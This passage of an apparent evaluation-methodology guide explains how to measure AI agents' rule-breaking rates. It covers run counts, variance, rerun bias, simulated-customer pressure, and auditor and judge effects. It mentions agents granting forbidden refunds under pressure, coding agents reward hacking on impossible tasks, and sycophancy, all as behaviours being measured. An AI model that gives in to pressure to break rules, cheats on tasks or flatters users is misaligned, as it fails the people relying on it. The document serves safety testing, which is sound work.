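The ratio *W*/*B* also limits how much repeats can help. Going from one run per scenario to infinitely many divides the variance by 1 + *W*/*B*. This factor is 4 in the refund example, so repeats could at most halve the standard error. For the programming problems its median was only 1.34, so unlimited repeats would have narrowed a typical model's interval by 14%. The models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, which left little random variation for repeats to average out.

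Nobody should carry the figure of 1.34 over to a test with simulated users. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used single answers at a low temperature and say that conversations need separate measurement. A simulated customer whose mood changes between runs adds to *W*, so the ratio is probably higher, but a scenario that tempts no agent at all adds to *B*. The shop can find out with a pilot of two or three runs per scenario, which is what they recommend. (Dividing runs unevenly can save more. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) reports that giving noisier tasks extra runs reduced the variance by 13% to 34% on average.)

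### Intraclass correlation and the effective number of runs

The balance between *B* and *W* is often expressed as a single number, the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. At 0, the verdict from one run predicts the next run of that scenario no better than the suite rate does. At 1, every run of a scenario gives the same verdict. For the refund suite, the variance between scenarios is 0.04 and the total variance is 0.16, so the intraclass correlation is 0.25.

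The intraclass correlation shows how many independent runs a set of repeated runs is worth:

effective number of runs = *nM* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × intraclass correlation)

With 20 scenarios run five times each, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the 100 runs are equivalent to 50 independent runs. The standard error is √(0.16/50) = 0.057, as before. In the simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, the 400 runs were equivalent to about 47. These effective numbers apply to claims about new scenarios, but all 100 or 400 runs count for claims about a fixed suite.

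*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the intraclass correlation of agents on two benchmarks. GAIA questions come in three levels of difficulty and call for reasoning, calculation and tool use. FRAMES questions require facts from several documents. Most models made 64 attempts at each of the 165 GAIA questions or at each of 50 questions chosen at random from FRAMES. On FRAMES, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models. On GAIA, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest.

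They treat a high intraclass correlation as a sign of a consistent agent, and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. Their results for the hardest GAIA level show a problem with this reasoning. The last two rows of the table follow from the rows above them.

| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.30 | 0.63 |
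| Between-question variance *B* | 0.019 | 0.160 |
| Within-question variance *W* | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Chance that two attempts at a question disagree | 9% | 19% |

GPT-5 has twice the intraclass correlation of GPT-4o, yet its verdicts change between attempts about twice as often. Its correlation is higher only because the questions vary much more in difficulty for GPT-5, whereas GPT-4o fails nearly all of them. If a refund assistant had a violation probability of 0.01 in every scenario, two runs would agree 98% of the time. Its intraclass correlation would still be 0, which Mustahsan and colleagues would class as poor reliability, although they mention that a low value can come from scenarios of similar difficulty. For rule-breaking, *W* is the better measure of consistency, and the intraclass correlation is best kept for planning how many runs to make.

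Mustahsan and colleagues advise 8 to 16 runs per task for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, the numbers at which their estimate of the intraclass correlation stabilized. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Much of this drop comes from how the estimate is calculated. With *n* runs per question, the observed rates have a variance of *B* + *W*/*n* across questions, and treating this as *B* makes the correlation too high when *n* is small. Zhou, Wen and colleagues subtract *W*/*n* first. With this correction, two or three runs on half their problems predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half to within about 0.1 on average.

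The advice also isn't about the precision of the rate. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, quadrupling the runs from 8 to 32 lowers the standard error of its accuracy only from about 3.1 percentage points to 2.8, because there are just 26 questions. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend spending a fixed budget on as many tasks as are available before adding repeats, which is also what the variance formula implies.

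One formula in their work should be avoided because it divides by the total number of attempts as if all were independent. For GPT-4o's 6.6% accuracy on the hardest level, it would give an interval of plus or minus 1.2 points. They report plus or minus 5.6 points, which is consistent with a calculation from question averages.

### One customer for five runs

Runs can also be correlated within a single scenario. Suppose the testers generate one persona for the grinder customer, who turns out to be furious, and use it for five runs. The five runs then include only one random draw of how much pressure the customer applies.

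Pressure accounted for 0.0567 of the refund example's run variance of 0.16. If five runs share it, the correlation between them is 0.0567 / 0.16, or 0.354, and the effective number of runs is

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.354) = 2.07

The team's five conversations with the same persona give about as much information as two independent ones. The standard error of the scenario's rate is 0.28, compared with 0.18 if the pressure had been drawn afresh for each conversation. Adding more runs with the same persona helps very little, since even an infinite number would be worth only 1 / 0.354, or 2.8, independent runs.

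This sharing is easy to overlook because the customer words her complaints differently in each run and the assistant's replies vary. It happens when a tester stores one persona with each scenario to make the test reproducible. If the software can draw a new persona before every run, the tester can avoid the problem without extra work.

Scenarios can also share a template, and twenty refund scenarios that differ only in the product are closer to one scenario than to twenty. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for questions about the same passage. Developers who build a suite from templates should count the templates when they claim that the suite covers new situations.

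### How many runs it takes to see a violation

A team doesn't need a rate if it only wants to know whether the assistant ever breaks the rule in a given scenario, and to have a transcript if it does.

If the violation probability is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs contain no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs enough runs to bring this below 5%:

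| Violation probability | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

If a fault appears in a small fraction *p* of conversations, a team needs about 3/*p* runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A team that runs each scenario five times will usually find a fault that appears in half of all conversations, but will miss one that appears in one conversation out of twenty about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

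A scenario with a violation probability of 0.05 needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of at least one violation. If all 20 scenarios in a suite have that probability, three runs of each are enough, because the 60 runs together give about the same chance. If only one scenario has the fault and nobody knows which, every scenario needs 59 runs, for a total of 1,180.

The numbers also depend on independence. The refund assistant has an overall violation probability of 0.20, so 14 runs with fresh customers have a 96% chance of including a violation. With one persona for all 14, half the time she is a mild customer who brings out a violation in only 2% of runs. The chance of seeing one falls to 61%:

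0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁴) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.80¹⁴) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.35¹⁴) = 0.61

A tester who only wants examples of the fault would do better to make every simulated customer furious. At a violation probability of 0.65, three runs are enough.

### Comparing two agents

Detecting a difference between two assistants takes more runs than estimating the rate of either. Researchers usually choose the number of runs with a power calculation. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a stated size if it exists. Most researchers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two assistants whose violation rates are equal.

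With both agents facing the same scenarios, *n* runs each, Miller gives the number of scenarios as

*M* = 7.85 × (*D* + *W*₁/*n* + *W*₂/*n*) / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference to detect, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two agents' within-scenario variances. *D* is the variance across scenarios of the gap between the agents' violation probabilities, and it is small if the same scenarios are hard for both. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen error rates.

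Suppose the shop wants to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two refund assistants. For simplicity, assume that both have the variances used above (*B* = 0.04 and *W* = 0.12) and that their violation probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios. (Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models.) Then *D* = 0.04 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04.

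| Runs of each scenario per agent | Scenarios needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 440 |
| 2 | 126 | 504 |
| 5 | 70 | 700 |
| Unlimited | 32 | |

A suite of 20 scenarios can't detect this difference with 80% power, however many times the team runs each one. With five runs per scenario, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about 19 percentage points. Researchers often test rule-breaking with suites of about this size, and many of the improvements they hope to find are smaller than that.

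In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, even if the answers have no randomness. In another, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

If the shop cares only about its 20 scenarios, *D* drops out, and ten runs of each scenario per assistant, or 400 runs in total, are roughly enough to detect a 10-point difference.

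The calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues is of this second kind. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 9 rounds of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Nine rounds of 500 problems for each of two agents come to 9,000 runs. That would establish which agent is better at those problems, but generalizing the advantage to other software involves a larger error.

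These numbers depend heavily on how far apart the agents are. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results to see how many of a benchmark's tasks are needed to reach the full benchmark's conclusion about which of two agents is better. For τ-bench, 25% of the tasks were enough, while SWE-bench Verified required 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, even 95% of the tasks left 27% of the comparisons undecided. When the question was whether one agent led by more than 10 points, 35% was enough. The full benchmark's conclusion may be wrong, so these percentages show how far a tester can cut the benchmark and still reach the same conclusion, not how many tasks are needed to find the better agent.

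### Rerunning only the failures

Extra runs can also make the violation rate less reliable if the tester chooses which scenarios get them after seeing the verdicts. Testers often rerun the scenarios that failed, in case the failure was a fluke, and record a pass if the second run passes.

Under this rule, a scenario counts as a violation only if the assistant fails it twice. If the assistant's violation probability is 0.20 in every scenario, the recorded rate is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Requiring a third failure would lower it to 0.008. These rates measure the chance that the assistant fails every attempt, which is 1 − pass@2 for two attempts and 1 − pass@3 for three.

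The size of the distortion depends on how much the scenarios differ. On average, the recorded rate is the mean of *p*², which equals the square of the suite rate plus *B*:

| Violation probabilities of the 20 scenarios | True suite rate | Recorded after rerunning failures once |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Ten at 0 and ten at 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Sixteen at 0 and four at 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

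The benefit is largest for an assistant that fails unpredictably and zero for one with a few consistent faults. Two assistants with the same true violation rate can therefore have measured rates that differ by a factor of five.

Rerunning is sometimes legitimate, for example when the server crashed or the simulated customer started acting as the assistant. But the same bias arises if testers look for such faults only in runs that ended in a violation. Suppose the true violation rate is 20% and the simulator makes a serious mistake in 30% of runs, whatever the verdict. If testers check only the violations and replace each faulty one with one new run, the recorded rate is 0.20 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20), or 15.2%, which is almost 5 points too low even though they replaced only faulty runs.

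To avoid this, testers can write down before the test what makes a run invalid, and have someone who can't see the verdicts apply that rule to every run, including the passes. They can also rerun a scenario as often as they like to check whether a failure was a fluke, provided they keep the first verdict in the suite rate and report the later runs separately.

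## Controlling the pressure and tracing where the variation comes from

More runs reduce the error due to chance, but customers may still behave differently with each assistant. The curt assistant broke the refund rule in 32.6% of conversations and the original in 20%, although both resist any given amount of pressure equally well. To separate the assistant's behaviour from the customers', testers can control what the customer does. They can also vary the customer's behaviour deliberately and measure how much the violation rate changes.

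The table lists six ways of controlling the customer, starting with the strictest.

| Design | What the tester fixes | What still varies | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Every word the customer writes | The agent's replies | Messages that respond to those replies |
| Pressure level assigned before the run | The instruction on how hard to push | The customer's wording, and how closely the simulator keeps to the level | Escalation that the agent provokes |
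| Agenda-driven simulator | The customer's goals and the conditions for each move | Her wording and some of her choices | Simplicity, since each message takes two steps |
| Branches from a shared beginning | Everything before one chosen message | Everything after it | Independence between runs |
| Detailed environment plan | The files, tools, records and the customer's role | The conversation | Variety in the situations |
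| Paired random seeds | The random numbers behind each choice of words | Nearly everything, once the conversations differ | Very little, but the gain is often small too |

### Scripts and assigned levels

A fixed script puts the same pressure on every agent. Its lines may not fit the agent's replies, but a tester can make this less likely by writing lines that make sense after almost any refusal, such as "I've read the policy and I still want my money back." PropensityBench's fixed schedule of messages avoids the problem in a similar way. However, a simulated user following such a script can't exploit a careless remark by the agent, which is how many real customers get their way.

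To assign a pressure level, the tester keeps the dynamic simulator and writes the level into its private instruction. At low pressure, the grinder customer asks for the refund and accepts the first refusal. At medium pressure, she asks three times and mentions that money is tight. At high pressure, she asks five times, claims that a colleague approved the refund and threatens to call her bank.

The simulated customer may not reach the pressure level set in the instructions, so someone who sees only the customer's messages should check the level reached. If violation rates are 65% with furious customers and 2% with mild ones, and a fifth of the customers meant to be furious turn out to be mild, the high-pressure rate falls to about 52% (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.524). The tester should keep these runs in the high-pressure group and report how many there were. One agent's apologies may calm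 the customer more often than another's, so dropping the mild runs could remove different conversations for each agent.

### Scoring both assistants on the same mix

Once the levels are assigned, the tester can measure a violation rate at each level and combine the rates using the same weights for both assistants. This is called standardisation. With the original mix of 50% low, 30% medium and 20% high pressure, both assistants have a combined rate of 0.20, and the gap between 0.20 and 0.326 disappears.

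The test doesn't have to follow the 50/30/20 mix. With 99 runs split equally between the three levels, the standard error of the standardised rate is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.0 points if the simulator drew each run's level at random from the mix. The equal split also includes 33 high-pressure runs instead of about 20, so the tester learns more about the assistant's main weakness. For the complaints line, where 60% of customers apply high pressure, the same 99 runs give a rate of 45.2%, with a standard error of 5.4 points.

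Ideally, the weights come from the shop's records of real conversations. If they are wrong, the standardised rate is a wrong forecast, but the comparison between these two assistants is still valid because their rates match at every level.

Standardisation also removes a real effect of the curt assistant, which annoys customers and so makes them push harder. A shop that wants to include this effect can assign customers a temperament instead of a level of pressure. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing a trait such as low patience before the conversation, along with rules for how the user reacts, and letting frustration grow or fade in response to the agent. Both assistants then start with the same customers, but the curt one can still anger them.

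### Why pressure measured afterwards misleads

The simpler method of sorting finished runs by the pressure each one reached can produce badly misleading violation rates, because the agent helps determine that pressure.

Suppose a customer asks politely for a refund, then insists, then threatens, stopping as soon as she gets it. The assistant has a 10% chance of giving in to each message, however strongly worded. Out of 1,000 runs, it grants the refund after the polite request in 100, after the insistence in 90 and after the threat in 81. It refuses all three times in the other 729.

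| Level | Violation rate, grouped by highest pressure reached | Violation rate, if the tester assigns the highest level in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% (100 of 100 runs) | 10% |
| Medium | 100% (90 of 90) | 19% |
| High | 10% (81 of 810) | 27% |

Grouping runs afterwards by the level of pressure the customer reached makes refunds look least likely when the customer makes threats, because a run ends at low pressure only if the assistant paid immediately. When the tester decides in advance how far the customer will go, the refund rate rises with each level, as expected when the customer gets more attempts.

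Tennenholtz and colleagues found a related problem in simulators trained on records of real conversations. Developers often use a model to label each finished conversation, for example as "frustrated user", then train a simulator to act out the label. But the agent in the records may have caused the frustration with unhelpful answers. The simulator learns to act frustrated whenever it gets that label, even when the agent answers perfectly.

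In their example, shoppers buy one product 80% of the time when an agent recommends it and another 20% of the time. An agent that recommended each product equally often made a sale in 50% of conversations. A new agent that always recommends the better product should make a sale in 80%, but a simulator trained on "bought" and "did not buy" labels from the old records would still give 50%. To fix this, they suggest that developers use only traits the user had before the conversation, update the user's state at each turn using only what has happened so far, or train the simulator to account for how the agent under test behaves.

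### Agendas, shared beginnings and planned environments

Telling a simulator to play a furious customer doesn't determine when she makes her threat. A simulator with an agenda keeps a separate list of what she still has to do. In ARGUS, Zheng and colleagues' simulator, a language model first turns the private instruction into a profile and a list of tasks, some with conditions. The simulator keeps the tasks in a stack, with the current one on top.

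Before each message, the model can add an item to the stack, remove a completed one, change one whose condition has been met, or leave the stack alone. If the refund assistant asks for an order number, the model puts "give the order number" on top and removes it once the customer has answered. If the assistant refuses, the model can change "ask for a refund" to "say that a colleague promised one". The model then writes the customer's message with the whole agenda in view. The wording still varies, and the model can misjudge whether a condition has been met.

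Zheng and colleagues scored simulators on consistency, obedience to instructions, progress towards the goal and format. With a large Qwen3 model playing the user, ARGUS scored 91.3% on the retail scenarios and 87.0% on the airline scenarios, compared with 73.1% and 75.1% for the benchmark's own simulator. The model that judged the behaviour also played the agent, so a check by an unrelated judge matters. Zheng and colleagues report that the scores agree well with human experts and GPT-5.4. But with a small model on another set of scenarios, ARGUS scored slightly lower than the ordinary simulator, at 76.0% compared with 76.5%.

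Better control also changed the agent's success rate, which rose from 50.4% to 64.4% in retail and fell from 47.2% to 42.4% in airline. A team that switches to an agenda-driven simulator therefore can't compare its new results with its old ones. No one has shown that ARGUS holds the pressure steady in a test where the customer pushes for a violation.

A different approach is to make two conversations identical up to a certain point. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) save the complete state of a test, including the database, before every user message. A language model then picks the user message whose replacement would probably change the agent's behaviour most. The simulator writes three alternatives, and the software continues the conversation with the one least similar to the original.

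In one airline conversation, the agent refused to cancel a booking because the customer had no proof of insurance. In a branch of that conversation, the customer supplied an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the booking even though the airline's records showed no insurance. With 12 conversations per scenario, replacing four full conversations with branches raised the number of failures found per 100,000 agent tokens from 13.6 to 16.2. The number of scenarios with at least one failure rose only from 78 to 81, averaged over three domains.

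Those branches are good for finding failures but not for estimating how often they occur, because the simulator is instructed to challenge the agent. To measure the effect of pressure, a tester could save the grinder conversation just after the first refusal and continue it several times with a calm reply and several times with a furious one. Any systematic difference between the two groups would come from that reply. Because the branches share everything before the reply, 20 branches from one beginning provide much less information than 20 separate conversations, so the tester would need many beginnings.

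Petri's auditor improvises files and tool results, so repeats of one short seed can turn into tests of different tasks with different opportunities to misbehave. Testers can prevent most of this by writing a detailed plan beforehand that specifies the target's standing instructions, its tools, the contents of the important files and the auditor's role. The conversation is still unscripted, and the auditor may stray from the plan. Testers also lose the variety of situations the auditor would have invented, so from ten repeats of one plan they learn more about that situation and less about others like it.

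### When pairing helps

Software draws its random choices from a list of numbers, and a seed is the starting value that determines the list. Running two systems with the same seed gives both the same list. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the effect on the comparison. For *n* pairs of runs,

variance of the difference = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance) / *n*

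If conditions that raise A's result also tend to raise B's, the covariance is positive and pairing cancels some of the noise. If the covariance is zero, pairing has no effect, and if it is negative, pairing makes the comparison noisier.

Sharma tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 seeds, the correlation between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one of the government's objectives, the estimated effect on a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when he paired the runs, and −0.097 to 0.018 when he treated them as independent.

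Conversations between language models probably benefit much less from a shared seed. With the same seed and identical software, the simulated customer can open both conversations with the same message. But once the two assistants reply differently, the simulator's input differs between the conversations, and so do its word probabilities. The same random number can then pick a different word. If one message is longer, the two conversations also stop using the same random numbers at the same points. Only the scenario, the private instruction and the opening message remain the same.

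Testers can pair these directly by storing the persona, pressure level and opening message and reusing them with both agents. The next table shows the effect of sharing only the pressure level in the refund test. It compares the original assistant with three others, using 100 runs of each and the 50/30/20 mix. The last assistant breaks the rule for 30% of polite customers, 15% of insistent ones and 5% of furious ones.

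| Original compared with | Levels drawn separately | Same random levels for both | Exactly 50, 30 and 20 runs for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt assistant | 5.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Flat assistant (20% at every level) | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Assistant that gives in to politeness | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

The figures are standard errors of the difference, in percentage points. Sharing random levels lowers the error when the same customers are hard for both assistants and raises it when they aren't. Fixing the number of runs at each level is at least as good in all three cases, because neither rate then depends on how many furious customers happen to be drawn.

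### Crossing agents, simulators and judges

To measure how much the result depends on the choice of simulator, testers run every agent with every simulator, which is called a crossed experiment. Controlling a single simulator can't show this dependence. Two agents, three simulators, 20 scenarios and five runs of each combination make 600 conversations. Adding judges requires no new conversations, since each judge can score the same 600 transcripts.

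Suppose the original and flat assistants each face the milder simulator and the harsh one, with these long-run violation rates:

| | Milder simulator | Harsh simulator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 9.65% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| Flat assistant | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 14.8% | 32.6% | 23.7% |

Each assistant's average is 3.7 points from the overall average of 23.7%, and this distance is the agent's effect. The simulator's effect, calculated the same way from the columns, is 8.9 points. These two effects alone would give the original assistant a rate of 18.5% with the milder simulator (23.7 + 3.7 − 8.9). Its actual rate is 8.9 points lower, and this difference is the interaction between agent and simulator. The interaction has the same size in all four cells.

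Squaring the effects gives 13.8 for the agent, 79 for the simulator and 79 for the interaction. The choice of agent therefore accounts for 8% of the variance between the cells, and the simulator and the interaction account for 46% each. With an interaction this large, the ranking of the agents may depend on the simulator, as it does here.

In a real test, chance makes each effect look bigger. With 100 independent runs in each cell, it would add about 4 on average to each of the three squares. Repeated runs let the tester estimate and subtract this amount. The tester can handle the judge in the same way, as a third factor. An interaction between agent and judge shows that a judge scores one agent more leniently than another. An experiment with only two or three simulators describes those simulators but gives a very poor estimate of how much simulators in general differ.

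### SimpleAudit and Petri

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *When No Benchmark Exists*, using SimpleAudit, their tool for comparing the safety of models. An auditor model plays the user, and a judge scores the conversation from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The targets were Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, each in a normal version and an "abliterated" one, altered to stop it refusing requests. Models of four sizes served as auditors and judges, but they were never smaller than the target. Each combination ran ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios.

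They report a partial η² (eta squared) of 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. It is tempting to read the first figure as half of all the variance, but the three add up to more than 1. Partial η² compares a factor only with the unexplained variation:

partial η² = factor's variation / (factor's variation + unexplained variation)

Converting the figures to a common total gives roughly 38% for the target, 14% for the auditor, 12% for the judge and 36% unexplained. These shares are approximate because the design wasn't fully balanced. The analysis included no interactions, so the unexplained part includes both chance differences between reruns and any tendency of an auditor or judge to favour particular targets.

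The targets in this analysis include models with their refusals removed, which increases the target's share of the variation. Among the normal models alone, the same conversion gives about 50% for the target, 23% for the auditor and 18% for the judge. So among the kind of models a buyer would choose between, the auditor and judge together accounted for almost as much of the variation as the target.

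Gautam and colleagues consider the auditor the most important choice in the set-up. A judge that is strict with every target lowers all the scores, so much of its effect disappears when the tester compares two targets, but a different auditor changes the conversations themselves. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the normal models scored so low that the differences between them nearly vanished. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the auditor should be about as capable as the targets. That makes differences easier to see, but a team that picks an auditor for this reason should check that another suitable auditor ranks the models in the same order.

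The evidence that ten reruns are enough is weaker than it looks. For normal models, a score from one run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run score, and a score from nine runs was only 0.9 points away. But those nine runs are among the ten, so the two scores are bound to be close. Judging by the scatter of single runs, a ten-run score is typically nearly 3 points from its long-run value.

Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour went through the same checks. Among normal models, the target's partial η² was 0.81, and the auditor's and judge's were at most 0.16. When altered models were included, the target's was only 0.20. That is odd, since the score separated normal and altered models almost perfectly, and it suggests that this analysis grouped the normal and altered versions of each model size together.

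The Petri analysis used only the two larger sizes of auditor and judge, while SimpleAudit's used all four, including small models that performed badly. Less varied auditors account for less of the variation, so Petri's smaller figures for auditor and judge don't prove that it is the steadier tool. Gautam and colleagues say that the figures aren't a comparison of the two tools' performance.

### What the auditor has read

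The same auditor can behave differently when a tester gives it extra material to read. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had two auditors use Petri to test two coding agents for reward hacking, here meaning cheating on impossible coding tasks. In some audits, the auditor got a real codebase as inspiration, and in others it got transcripts of the target's earlier attempts at a benchmark for similar cheating. Three judges scored about 20 audits per combination on a scale from 1 to 10.

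| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 testing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same target can score 1.3 or 9.1, depending on what its auditor has read. Giving auditors the codebase lowered the score in the two pairs where it was high enough to fall, and giving them the transcripts raised it in all four. The auditors who got the transcripts also got the benchmark's abstract, and in a follow-up the abstract alone produced most of the increase. So the auditors seem to have learned more from a short description of the cheating than from examples of the target's behaviour.

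Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the codebase. The codebase may have limited the auditor to a situation in which cheating was less tempting, or a more realistic situation may have made the target behave better. The judges found the audits more realistic in the two pairs where the score fell, but this doesn't rule out the first explanation.

The effects didn't hold in every case. When the researchers described reward hacking to the auditors in different terms, transcripts made no clear difference, but another set of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs. Neither transcripts nor codebases had a consistent effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy (agreeing with the user when the user is wrong).

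The sycophancy results also show an interaction like the one in the refund example, though it doesn't reverse the ranking. With nothing extra to read, DeepSeek scored 2.4 points higher than Grok when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, and 5.1 points higher when Grok was. The change in the gap is about three standard errors. It is one of several comparisons that could have stood out by chance, but a report using only one of these auditors would have given a quite different gap depending on which one it used.

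### When the judge is wrong

Every rate so far depends on correct verdicts. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared verdicts with outcomes that a program could mostly check in the database, using customer service conversations from τ-bench's successor. Three people rated 150 conversations without knowing the outcomes. Of the 40 conversations they found satisfactory, 23 (57.5%) had failed the customer's task. The failure rate in the whole sample was almost the same, at 57.3%, so a satisfactory rating did not help predict success.

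A language-model judge did better when given the agent's tool calls and instructions to check the policy and the result. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. It also ranked 25 agent configurations in nearly the same order as their actual success rates, with a correlation of 0.94.

The judge was much less reliable for agents of similar quality. When two success rates were less than 10 points apart, it preferred the less successful agent in 31% of pairs, with a 95% interval of 12% to 50%. Some of those pairs are so close that the success rates could be in the wrong order, so the judge won't have picked the worse agent every time. Averaging four judges left the figure at 31%, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Judges also favoured related models. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave agents higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap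 was 0.75 points wider on a 7-point scale when the agent was another Claude model.

Bodhwani and colleagues studied task success, so their figures don't apply directly to rule-breaking. Seeing the tool calls probably matters for judging violations too, because a judge that reads only the messages can't determine whether the refund assistant issued a refund after writing "I'll see what I can do."

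Small judge errors distort the measured violation rate most when violations are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real violations and wrongly reports a violation in 5% of clean runs. The 90% is roughly how often SimpleAudit's two better local judges agreed with GPT-5 that a failure was serious.

| True violation rate | Real violations caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 4.95% | 5.85% |
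| 2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| 40% | 36% | 3% | 39% |

At a true rate of 2%, the reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the reported violations are false. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Halving the true rate to 1% lowers the reported rate by less than a point, so a team could fix half its violations and see almost no improvement. At a true rate of 40%, the same judge's reported rate is almost exactly right, because the violations it misses nearly balance its false alarms.

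If the tester knows both error rates, arithmetic recovers the true rate:

(reported rate − false alarm rate) / (share of violations caught − false alarm rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

When violations are rare, the correction is sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the tester assumes a false alarm rate of 4%, the corrected violation rate is 3.1%, and at 6% it is 0.8%. Measuring the false alarm rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 clean runs labelled by hand.

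Reading only the runs that the judge flags takes less work. In 1,000 runs with a true rate of 2%, the judge flags about 67, and a careful reader would find that 18 of them are real violations. The judge misses two more among the other 933 runs, so the checked rate is 1.8%, much closer to the true rate than the judge's 6.7%. The grinder scenario doesn't need a reader, because a program can check whether a refund went through on the order.

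## Reporting results by scenario when runs are few

A program can check every refund verdict, but that doesn't increase the number of runs. Suppose the assistant granted the late refund once in five runs of the grinder scenario. Reporting this as "1 of 5" is better than reporting "20%", because "20%" could also mean 200 violations in 1,000 runs, and readers can calculate the percentage from the count.

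The count doesn't show how far the scenario's violation probability might be from the observed rate, so the testers should also report a confidence interval. The usual formula for this interval is unreliable with so few runs.

### Intervals for three, five or ten runs

For an observed rate *r* over *n* runs, the usual 95% interval is

*r* ± 1.96 × √( *r*(1 − *r*) / *n* )

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. After 1 violation in 5 runs, it gives an interval from −15% to 55%, which includes impossible values. After 0 violations in 5 runs, *r*(1 − *r*) is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though five runs can't prove that the assistant never breaks the rule.

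Three other methods avoid this. The Wilson interval contains every violation probability *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. It calculates the standard error from *p* instead of from *r*, so the interval doesn't collapse when *r* is zero. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

( *r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, is calculated directly from the binomial probabilities of the counts. If the assistant broke the rule in *x* of *n* runs, the upper limit is the violation rate *p* at which *x* or fewer violations would have a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more would have a 2.5% chance. If there were no violations, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

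The third method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which violation probabilities are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *x* violations in *n* runs, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*)

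With *a* = *b* = 1, the prior treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The 95% Bayesian interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior.

| Violations | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, Beta(1,1) prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% | 0% to 71% | 0.6% to 60% |
| 1 of 3 | −20% to 87% | 6% to 79% | 0.8% to 91% | 7% to 81% |
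| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% | 29% to 100% | 40% to 99% |
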